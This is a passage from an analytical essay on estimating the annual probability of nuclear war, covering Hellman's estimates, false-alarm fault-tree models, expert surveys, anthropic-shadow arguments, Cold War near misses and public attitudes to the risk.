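This does not rule out an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, which adds up to a 63 per cent chance of war within a thousand years, so someone who accepts that figure also expects a war in that time. If a major crisis comes once in 66 years, a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and Hellman would have to show that war was close to certain over that many crises to exclude 0.1 per cent. If crises are also the only route to war, an annual probability of 1 per cent means that about two in three major crises end in a major nuclear war, which is higher than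 even Kennedy's odds. An annual probability of 0.3 per cent requires only one in five. So either smaller crises and accidents account for much of Hellman's 1 per cent, or the bottom of his range is easier to defend than the middle.

Hellman has found support for his estimate of 1 per cent a year. He informally polled about a thousand people over ten years, and the vast majority agreed that 10 per cent seemed too high and 0.1 per cent too low. Their agreement is weak evidence because he had proposed those limits. William Perry, a former secretary of defence with a doctorate in mathematics, also endorses 1 per cent. A former senior defence official from the Trump administration told Hellman that he would not rule out 10 per cent.

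Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, estimates a different crisis rate from two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the false alarm of 1983. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years had passed without a third. The best estimate of the average gap is the total time observed divided by the number of completed gaps. Only one gap had been completed, so the estimate is 57 years. Graves then treats the chance that such an incident triggers a nuclear war as uncertain, with an average of 44 per cent, and reports an 11 per cent chance of war over 40 years. However, combining the two averages would give about 27 per cent, so the published figure cannot follow from them alone.

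All these calculations average over calm and dangerous years. Hellman thinks the worst month of the missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk over 66 years. He uses a constant rate for the future only because nobody knows when the next such month will come. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from 1.1 per cent a year to about 17 per cent.

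### Launching on a false alarm

Hellman's chain starts with a political confrontation, but a war could also start because a warning system failed on an ordinary day. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had already launched. They use a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen together, and add the rates of failures that would each be enough alone.

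The tree follows the American procedure for handling a warning, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian procedure works similarly. When a sensor picks up a possible attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to examine the data. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference. This brings in the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles land.

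Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis, a first-level alarm can also reach the leaders merely because nobody has explained it in time. If such alarms take *y* minutes to explain on average, and the durations follow the usual exponential distribution, the chance that one is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). With an average of two minutes, 0.7 per cent of alarms would remain unexplained after ten minutes and 8 per cent after five. The time available to explain an alarm ranges from about half an hour for missiles launched from the other country to practically none for missiles from a submarine close to the coast.

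The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year. There were two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues draw on Hellman for the annual probability of a crisis, using a range of 0 to 6 per cent with 2 per cent as the most likely value. They assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

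History provides no examples of the last two steps, the promotion of a false alarm to a Missile Attack Conference and a leader's decision to launch, so their probabilities cannot be estimated from past failures. Barrett and colleagues start by assuming that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which nothing went wrong. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). Ten harmless alarms would give one in twelve, and a hundred would give about one in a hundred. The method therefore tends to give high estimates when data are scarce, even though the true probability might be far smaller. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge an odd side effect, that assuming fewer false alarms raises the estimated chance that each one is promoted.

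They ran the model 10,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges. In the main version, which allows a mistaken launch in calm periods as well as in crises, the median was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. A second version assumes that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods. Its median was 0.3 per cent and its mean 1 per cent, so about half of the mean risk in the main version comes from calm periods.

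The top of the main range is 350 times the bottom, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely on the ranges and overall trends more than on any specific value. They think that some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the model may still understate the risk because it omits many kinds of failure. The model is more useful for comparing precautions. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

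### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Hellman's model and the false-alarm model each cover part of the danger. Baum and colleagues set out to describe all of it. Their model has two main branches, which they combine in one equation:

λ_NW = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_NW is the yearly rate of nuclear war. The first product covers deliberate first strikes, where λ_T is the rate of threatening events and P_T is the chance that such an event leads a state to strike first. The second covers mistaken retaliation, where λ_F is the rate at which states wrongly conclude that they are under nuclear attack and P_F is the chance that they respond with nuclear weapons.

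The first branch contains six scenarios. The threatening event can be a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and each can escalate on purpose or by accident. The second branch contains eight. Four begin with a real explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm, which might come from a military exercise, a harmless rocket launch, human error or a technical fault.

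Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents as evidence for the model, including the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. They declined to calculate a probability because, they write, doing so would have required "considerable guesswork" and the answer would probably have been badly wrong. The list shows how often a dangerous sequence of events began, but the probability of war also depends on how close each one came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about that. Baum and colleagues cite one study that finds many close calls and another that finds none since 1945.

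Bennett, writing in the same Johns Hopkins volume as Hellman, adds that secrecy leaves the public list of close calls biased and incomplete. Better research could lengthen the list, and he thinks a fuller one could help set a lower bound on the risk, though it would not give a precise estimate.

Baum and colleagues declined to give a number even though one of them, Anthony Barrett, had led the work on the false-alarm model five years earlier, and Seth Baum had also worked on it. They hoped that later research would fill in the missing values. Their literature review found only nine studies from seven decades of nuclear weapons that had modelled or quantified the probability of nuclear war or some part of it.

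### Asking experts directly

Surveys can produce estimates without an explicit model. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 who answered gave a mean of 29 per cent, or about 3.4 per cent a year. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Barrett and colleagues, who used the survey as an input, report that the most common answer was only 5 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent a year. Some very high answers pulled the mean well above that.

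The survey is also a poor guide to the risk of war between states, because 79 per cent of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than governments to carry out the attack. Barrett and colleagues multiplied the survey's probabilities by 0.79 to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism. The same method would attribute 21 per cent of the mean, or about 0.6 per cent a year, to attacks by governments. This is a rough guess, because the share of experts who think terrorists are the more likely attackers is not the same as the share of the risk that terrorists pose.

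A more recent survey, from 2024, used a narrower question. The Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (forecasters with a strong measured record of accuracy) how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. At a constant rate, these are equivalent to about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

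Even the experts' figure is only a quarter of Hellman's central estimate, although the survey question covers more kinds of war. A war between India and Pakistan that killed 10 million people would count, whereas Hellman estimated the chance of a full-scale war. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters is harder to interpret. People who already think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to study it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and their accuracy on those questions may not carry over to a rare event twenty years away.

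The Doomsday Clock, which often appears alongside such figures, does not express a probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced it in 1947, and its experts decide how close to "midnight" to set the hands. No formula connects the setting to a chance of war, so two minutes to midnight does not mean twice the risk of four minutes. The clock showed seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the Bulletin could respond. Since 2007 the setting has also reflected climate change, so a move towards midnight need not mean that nuclear war has become more likely.

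### What each figure refers to

The table gives the main estimates as annual probabilities. Where a source gave a figure for a longer period, the annual figure assumes the risk was the same every year.

| Estimate | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1953 | Nuclear war | 10% |
| RAND, early 1960s | Nuclear war | About 1% |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1970 | Nuclear war | 0.5% (median), 1% (mean) |
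| Office of Civil Defense, 1970 | Nuclear war | 1% (median), 2% (mean) |
| FEMA, 1983 | Nuclear war | 0.1% or less |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 3.4% (mean), 0.5% (most common answer) |
| Hellman, 2008 | Nuclear use after a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) |
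| Lloyd's, 2018 | Destruction of all principal US, Russian and Chinese cities | 0.11% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Experts, 2024 | Nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths | 0.25% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths | 0.05% (median) |

Only the first five estimates date from the Cold War. The later ones mostly describe a world with smaller arsenals and, for much of the time, better relations between Washington and Moscow. ajj uses the size of American nuclear forces to compare the risk in the two periods. The United States had 3,750 warheads in 2020, about 14 per cent of the 26,008 it had in 1970, and on this and similar measures ajj puts the risk since 1992 at 5 to 20 per cent of its Cold War level. But arsenal size is a poor measure of the chance of war, because having fewer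 warheads would make a war less destructive without necessarily making a false alarm less likely.

The models draw partly on Cold War evidence, such as the missile crisis and the false alarms of 1977 to 1983, so they have some bearing on that period. Estimates made at the time are better evidence of what officials believed while they were running the risk. Apart from RAND's in 1953, those estimates range from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

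### Whether the numbers are only intuition

Many people who work on nuclear weapons distrust all such figures. *A Perfect Record*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative publication about the safety of American nuclear weapons, lists the difficulties of assessing an event that has never happened: data are scarce, nobody can be sure they have thought of every way a system might fail, and the assessments are subjective. Human error and judgement are especially hard to represent.

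Hellman suggests that the crew of the submarine B-59 had around a 25 per cent chance of firing its nuclear torpedo. Two officers had to agree, and if each had an independent 50 per cent chance of wanting to fire, the chance that both did was one in four. But their decisions were not independent, because both men were in the same overheated submarine, under the same explosions. In some accounts three officers had to agree and two were in favour, so Hellman gives each a two-thirds chance and gets about 30 per cent. This estimate is higher, even though requiring a third officer's agreement could only have made a launch less likely. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses about the officers' state of mind, and the details of the incident remain in dispute.

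Hellman replies that a rough estimate is enough to decide whether nuclear policy needs to change. If deterrence failed once in 100 million years on average, about as often as an asteroid large enough to cause extinction strikes the Earth, no change would be needed. If it failed once in a hundred years, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. These rates differ by a factor of a million, so we could distinguish them even with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also argues that people who reject changes to nuclear policy as too risky already rely on some estimate of the present risk, and that leaving it unstated only makes it harder to examine.

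Hellman also argues that there can be data on the risk of a catastrophe before one has happened. Until July 2000 the supersonic airliner Concorde had never had a fatal crash. That month a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, six of which had led to a punctured tank. The first two steps of the accident had therefore happened repeatedly, and an analyst could have seen the danger before any fire or crash. Hellman thinks near misses can provide similar evidence about nuclear war, and that war games could help to estimate the probability of the later steps. In 2018 the general in charge of American nuclear forces described an exercise that had ended in global nuclear war.

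The comparison with Concorde supports Hellman's method more than his figures. Concorde's operators had 57 tyre failures to study, while Hellman has one major crisis. Engineers could also use data from other aircraft to learn how often leaking fuel ignites. War games are a weaker substitute for such data, because the players know nobody will die and the organisers may push a scenario towards nuclear use to study it.

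Agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them draw on others. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. Perry endorsed a figure Hellman had already reached, and ajj cites both Perry's endorsement and Kennedy's averaged odds as sources for 1 per cent. The official estimates of the 1960s and 1970s predate this work, but the people who made them had all lived through the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

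Hellman's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Cold War risk was negligible, since no estimate in the table is close to one in 100 million. But the precedent argument needs a more precise estimate, because it uses the size of the risk as a benchmark. An annual probability of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 4 per cent over 45 years, and 3 per cent a year adds up to about 75 per cent. None of the methods is reliable enough to show with confidence where between those two figures the Cold War risk falls.

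## What decades without nuclear war show about the risk

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Avey (2023) recalls that many people at the start of the nuclear era expected further use unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control. In *How Dangerous?*, a critique of nuclear alarmism, Gavin (2020) writes that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. One conclusion people draw from this record is that the risk was small, which would make the precedent argument's first premise false. Another is that running a large risk was sound, which would support the argument.

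### What eighty quiet years can rule out

If the annual probability of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80.

| Annual probability | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for this long would have been about one in 4,600, so we can dismiss a constant risk that high. RAND's 1953 estimate of 10 per cent could still have been right, because it assumed an unusually dangerous year, and one such year would pass without nuclear war nine times out of ten. The record is much less useful for comparing low estimates. Avoiding nuclear war for this long was very likely at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and nearly an even chance at 1 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two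 to one. It would take some 330 years without nuclear war to favour it by twenty to one.

Statisticians often summarise a record like this with an upper bound. They find the annual probability of nuclear war, *p*, at which there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for *n* years, and treat anything higher as implausible. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 3.7 per cent a year for 80 years, and 6.4 per cent for the 45 years of the Cold War alone.

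The bound excludes only annual probabilities above 3.7 per cent, which would have made war over 80 years more than 95 per cent likely. The annual estimates that Graves collects range from one in a million to 7 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against the highest of these but is compatible with most of the others.

Bayes's theorem shows how decades without nuclear war should change an earlier estimate of the risk. We multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that annual risks of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent are equally likely. After 80 years without nuclear war, their probabilities are 67, 33 and 0.02 per cent, and the average estimate has fallen from nearly 4 per cent a year to 0.4 per cent. Almost all of that fall comes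 from eliminating the 10 per cent hypothesis. Someone who considered only the two lower figures, and initially gave 0.1 per cent a one-in-ten chance of being right, would now give it about one in five.

The record is equally weak evidence on whether nuclear weapons kept the peace. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimates that before 1945 a general war between great powers began in about 2.5 per cent of the years that started without one. At that rate, there was a 19 per cent chance of 66 years without a general war even if nuclear weapons deterred nobody. Lundgren starts with no firm view about what share of such wars nuclear threats prevent, then updates on the 66 years. His average estimate is 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from 0.5 to 99.94 per cent. The absence of war is therefore not enough to support the claim that the gamble was sound because deterrence worked.

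### If the danger lay in a few crises

The constant-rate calculation assumes that nuclear war was equally likely in every year. Steward, in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, counts only three occasions when it was a credible prospect: the Cuban missile crisis, the Middle East war of 1973 and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. If each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, there was a 73 per cent chance of getting through all three. If each had the odds Kennedy gave for Cuba, that chance falls to 30 per cent at one in three, or 12.5 per cent at even odds. By the usual 5 per cent standard, three peaceful endings rule out only a chance of war above 63 per cent in each crisis. Steward thinks we cannot tell from the evidence whether to expect a nuclear war once in 100 years or once in 10,000. He calls the habit of hailing Cuba as a triumph of deterrence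 "retrospective overconfidence".

Even if the risk was concentrated in a few crises, the limit on the total is the same, because the chance of peace is still the product of the chances of surviving each danger. But we then learn little from a quiet year about how a crisis would go. Lundgren writes that from the mid-1970s both superpowers were under growing pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming ones could destroy them. His model gives a crisis on the scale of Cuba a 37 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war in those years, compared with 14 per cent in 1962. Both figures depend on his guesses about how leaders would have reacted. No such crisis occurred between 1976 and 1989, so the peace of those years cannot confirm or refute the higher figure.

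The estimated risk of a crisis that ended peacefully can depend on assumptions about how war would have started. Lundgren takes the midpoint between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's as his starting estimate for 1962, which gives a 21.3 per cent chance of nuclear war. He assumes that a nuclear war would first have required a major military move, such as an invasion of Cuba, and that such a move had an even chance of leading to one. Nobody made such a move, which lowers his estimate to 11.5 per cent. For two crises of the same size, his estimate is 14.3 per cent, but it rises to 19.7 per cent if war could instead have grown out of smaller provocations that did happen, such as the shooting down of an American spy plane.

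### Only survivors can count quiet years

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Every generation able to look back would find no such war, however dangerous its past had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make this argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave no survivors to observe them. They argue that people who rely on historical frequency systematically underestimate how likely observer-destroying events are.

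Their main example is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary planets. Each has an even chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and its inhabitants survive an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 planets with historians, and on 50 of them, or 1 in 11, the historians find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions were always fatal, no historian would ever find one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to extinguish humanity.

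Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic, which shows how many eruptions historians should expect in their past if they already know the true chance of one. But Thomas thinks real historians face a different question. They have to estimate the chance from the record, and their own survival is part of the evidence.

Suppose 1,000 worlds face a 0.1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, another 1,000 face a 10 per cent risk, and any nuclear war kills everyone. After 80 years, about 923 worlds in the first group would still have inhabitants, compared with an expected 0.2 in the second. All the survivors would have seen no nuclear war, but nearly all of them would live in the safer group. Decades without nuclear war are therefore evidence against a 10 per cent annual risk, and the fact that only survivors can observe them does not weaken this evidence at all.

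Thomas also compares two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from finding that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. To decide which study our position resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence of low risk. Thomas sees no reason why an Earthling who knows the same facts should reach a different conclusion.

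Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute his assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way, for example by being 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads. Some theories start instead with a person who does not yet know which of the world's inhabitants they are. For such a person, learning their identity can make worlds with fewer people more probable. Thomas objects that, on these theories, our beliefs about an ordinary coin toss would depend on how many people its result might bring into existence.

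The selection effect is also weaker for nuclear war than for an event that kills everyone, because many people would probably survive and remember the war. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a student's research essay, extends the selection argument to any catastrophe that greatly reduces the population. Thomas's reply covers this case, because his analysis includes disasters that people sometimes survive. If he is right, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about low levels of risk mainly because 80 years is a short time.

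### The dispute over false alarms

Near misses offer more evidence than a simple count of wars, but researchers disagree about how near they were. Three false alarms show why.

In 1979, American warning displays showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Press accounts blamed a training tape, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by Lundgren, found that simulated attack data had passed onto the live displays during work on a new computer system. The data also went to the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces.

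In 1983, sunlight on Soviet satellite sensors triggered a false alarm of five American missiles. Petrov had no hard evidence that the alarm was false, but he reported it as false to his superiors, which by Lundgren's account broke standard procedure. He later explained that the system was only months old, that an attack with just five missiles made no sense, and that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut.

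In 1995 the Russian warning system misidentified a scientific rocket from Norway as a missile from an American submarine. Officials brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch.

Sagan uses accidents and false alarms to answer the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Benoît Pelopidas, another political scientist, puts more emphasis on luck. A 2014 report he co-wrote for the research institute Chatham House argues that individuals prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying protocol. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he warns that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

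*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais 2017) disagrees. It examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were responsible and careful. It rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". An older essay, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, supports part of this view, pointing out that accidents do not cause wars unless somebody decides to fight, and that governments can constrain those decisions as well as prevent accidents.

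Both sides can cite the 1983 alarm as evidence. The safeguard worked if it was an officer who could weigh a computer's warning against common sense, but if it was the official procedure, it failed and Petrov's disobedience made up for it. To choose between these readings, we would have to know how many other officers would have done the same, and what Soviet leaders would have done if a warning had reached them. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, finds the same difficulty with the submarine B-59, because we do not know whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments.

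Lundgren's estimate of the risk depends heavily on the 1983 alarm. He counts it as a mistake by the Soviet command system, the only time in 66 years that anyone took a mishap for an enemy attack. He puts the chance that a mishap would cause a nuclear war during the Cold War at 35 per cent with the incident included and 15 per cent without it.

The alarms of 1979 and 1995 fit Tertrais's account better. In 1979 the missiles existed only in the simulated data, so checking the sensors could expose the error. In 1995 the warning concerned a single rocket. Lundgren's assumptions imply roughly a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war from the 1979 alarm and 1 per cent from the 1995 one. But neither alarm happened during a confrontation between the superpowers. Bennett explains that in a crisis leaders have less time, forces are on higher alert with fewer safeguards, and people are more ready to believe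 that an attack is real. A false alarm could therefore be much harder to correct during a crisis like that of October 1962.

Each near miss suggests that dangerous errors are common, but also that they are survivable, since the error did not lead to war. A longer list of near misses, including those still secret, would therefore not necessarily mean a higher risk. Bennett notes that most known cases are American because the United States has declassified the most documents. The missing Soviet cases would raise the estimated risk most if some of them only narrowly avoided war.

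A few such cases can outweigh all the others. If 48 of Tertrais's 49 episodes each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, their combined risk would be about 5 per cent. A single episode with a 10 per cent chance would be about twice as dangerous as the other 48 combined. Tertrais could therefore be right about nearly every case, and the total risk could still have been large. His evidence is a good answer to the claim that the world was constantly close to nuclear war, but it does not show that the rare exceptions were safe.

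### Judging a gamble by how it ended

Hatfield's *Luck in war* opens with two American defence secretaries' explanations of how the Cold War turned out. Robert McNamara said that both sides "absolutely lucked out" in the Cuban missile crisis. Donald Rumsfeld credited the Cold War victory to the resolve and courage of free nations, not to fate or luck. People who accept Rumsfeld's explanation will probably think better of the decisions that led to the outcome, even though the leaders who made them could not have known the result.

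Suppose two governments, with the same information and the same alternatives, each take a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If only one avoids war, many people would praise its nerve and condemn the other's recklessness, though both made the same decision. To judge the decision fairly, we have to ask what each government knew, what it stood to gain and what else it could have done. Stigler (2016) judges Kennedy this way in *The Danger of False Peril*, and finds it sobering that a president would start a crisis while believing that war was so likely, whether or not that belief was too pessimistic.

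Relief can also make people worry less about a danger that remains. Scouras writes that concern about Russian nuclear weapons plummeted after the Soviet Union collapsed, amid disbelief at "our good fortune". National security planners gave nuclear matters much lower priority, although thousands of the weapons still existed.

Even if Thomas is right that survivors can estimate a past risk, their approval of having run it is subject to a selection effect. Suppose that everyone in a society that avoids nuclear war later approves of having run the risk, and that everyone in a society that suffers one condemns it. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, 92 per cent of societies would approve after 80 years. At 3 per cent a year, only 9 per cent would. But a society that looks back on 80 years of peace will approve whether the annual risk was 0.1 or 3 per cent. Its approval adds nothing to what the peace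 already shows about the size of the risk, and it cannot show that people would have agreed to the risk beforehand. To judge whether they would have, we need to know what they understood and said while the war could still have happened.

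## Whether the public knew of the risk and agreed to it

The second premise of the precedent argument is that the societies that ran the nuclear risk knew of it and tolerated it. In the regulators' sense, tolerating a risk means living with it willingly and with confidence in the controls. A whole public can do this, rather than merely endure the risk, only if people know roughly how large it is, have a say in whether to run it, and have an alternative.

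### What governments kept secret

Some of the most dangerous incidents of the Cold War became public only decades later. The public learned of the near miss aboard the submarine B-59 forty years after it happened, and Scouras presumes that other close calls are still unknown. The Soviet government hid the false alarm of September 1983, and the world heard of Petrov's decision only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up. Kennedy's aides concealed his promise to remove the American missiles from Turkey until the late 1980s. Until then, Americans could believe that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, and that such confrontations were safer than they were.

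Other incidents made the news quickly, but without the details that made them alarming. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash, but the public did not learn until 2013 of a 1969 memo in which an engineer at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Newspapers reported the false alarm of 1979 within days. By 1980 an attentive reader knew that bombers crashed and warning computers failed, but could not tell how close any of these failures had come to causing a nuclear explosion or a war.

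Official estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war were also hard to find. The surviving figures from RAND, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of Civil Defense come from technical papers that even Hellman did not find. If the figures had been published more widely, voters would have learned what officials believed, but not necessarily where the danger came from, because according to Scouras, leaders on both sides worried mainly about a deliberate attack.

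### What people expected

Even so, ordinary Americans' estimates were close to the official ones. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies from 1945 onwards, most of them surveys of American adults. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey saw a one-third chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes, and people in a Chicago survey saw a chance of one half. If the respondents had about 40 years left to live, these answers correspond to the following constant annual probabilities:

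1 − (2/3)^(1/40) ≈ 1.0%

1 − (1/2)^(1/40) ≈ 1.7%

Both are within the 0.5 to 2 per cent range that American agencies gave around 1970. They also fit another of Fiske's findings, that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years, since a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to only about 10 per cent over a decade.

The match may be partly luck. Both surveys were local, and "one third" and "one half" are natural answers for someone who has no idea. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) describes biases in how both lay people and experts judge risks, so neither group's figures are measurements. Still, the surveys make it hard to believe that the public thought the danger negligible. People had been even more pessimistic in the early 1950s, when they put the chance of another world war at about 50 per cent and most assumed it would be nuclear.

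People also had a fair idea of what a nuclear war would do to them. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but Fiske reports that by the 1980s people no longer believed this. People who expected to die in a nuclear war could still have trusted deterrence to prevent one, though.

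Fiske combines Americans' own estimates of the chance of war and the chance of dying in it, and calculates that they gave themselves about one chance in three of being killed in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most took no action, such as writing to their representatives, signing petitions or giving money to campaigns. Fiske compares the average American to a cancer patient with the same odds who would like effective treatment but rarely thinks about the illness and goes on with her normal life. Some people would call this patient brave and others would say she was in denial, but in either case she has not agreed to have cancer.

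Alarm faded quickly even after the most dangerous episode of the period. *Poll Trends*, a review of surveys about the Cuban missile crisis, shows that 31 per cent of Americans named Cuba as the country's most important problem immediately after the settlement, but only 3 per cent did by September 1963. A problem can drop off this list because another has become more urgent, as civil rights had by that summer. The danger over Cuba had also declined, so the fall does not show that the public had got used to the risk.

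One study in Fiske's review, which sorted people by their attitude to nuclear war, helps to explain why calm is poor evidence of consent. "Romanticists" believed that human goodness would prevent a nuclear war, and reported little anxiety. "Altruistic fatalists" also reported little anxiety, though they thought that war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. "Deterrentists" saw a moderate probability of war and felt some worry. They come closest to tolerating the risk in the regulators' sense, but they were not the calmest group. Fiske suggests that most people stayed inactive partly because they did not expect their actions to make a difference.

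### How much safer people wanted the world to be

A more direct way to find out whether people tolerate a risk is to ask them how large it should be. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe surveys that asked people how risky each of a wide range of hazards was, how risky it should be and how strictly the government should regulate it.

*Rating the Risks*, which describes an earlier survey by the same team, explains the scoring. Respondents gave the least risky of 30 activities and technologies a score of 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. Nuclear weapons were not on the list, but the team included them in a larger survey of 90 hazards. According to *Perceived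 Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993), 90 women and 85 men rated each of those hazards on 18 characteristics in 1978 and 1979, and a repeat in 1987 produced similar results.

One of the scales came close to measuring whether people tolerated nuclear weapons. Respondents rated whether a hazard was one that people had "learned to live with and can think about reasonably calmly", or one that they greatly dreaded. Across the hazards in the survey, Slovic and colleagues found that the more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, dread was higher for hazards that threatened future generations or could kill many people at once. Nuclear weapons have both features to an extreme degree.

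The surveys are strong evidence that people did not accept the nuclear risk, if accepting it means seeing no need to reduce it further. They are weaker evidence that people refused to tolerate it, because wanting a risk reduced is part of what the regulators mean by tolerating it. Someone can drive to work and also want safer roads, for example, and Slovic and colleagues report that respondents thought current risks too high for most activities, including many that people kept choosing every day.

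Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them pleasure or economic benefits, so a rating seems to reflect the harm minus the benefit. A respondent who believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace might therefore have given them a lower risk rating than someone who expected the same number of deaths but saw no benefit. This is a guess, because they left warfare out of their analysis on the grounds that ordinary risk managers do not deal with it. The samples were also small or unrepresentative of the country.

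The surveys show why the public and the experts could disagree about such a risk even when both had their facts right. Experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of people a technology kills in an average year. By that measure, nuclear weapons were among the safer technologies of the Cold War, because nobody died in a nuclear attack after 1945. Lay people could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their risk ratings also reflected how bad a disaster could be. The lay approach makes more sense for a danger that consists almost entirely of one possible disaster.

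### From the test ban to the freeze

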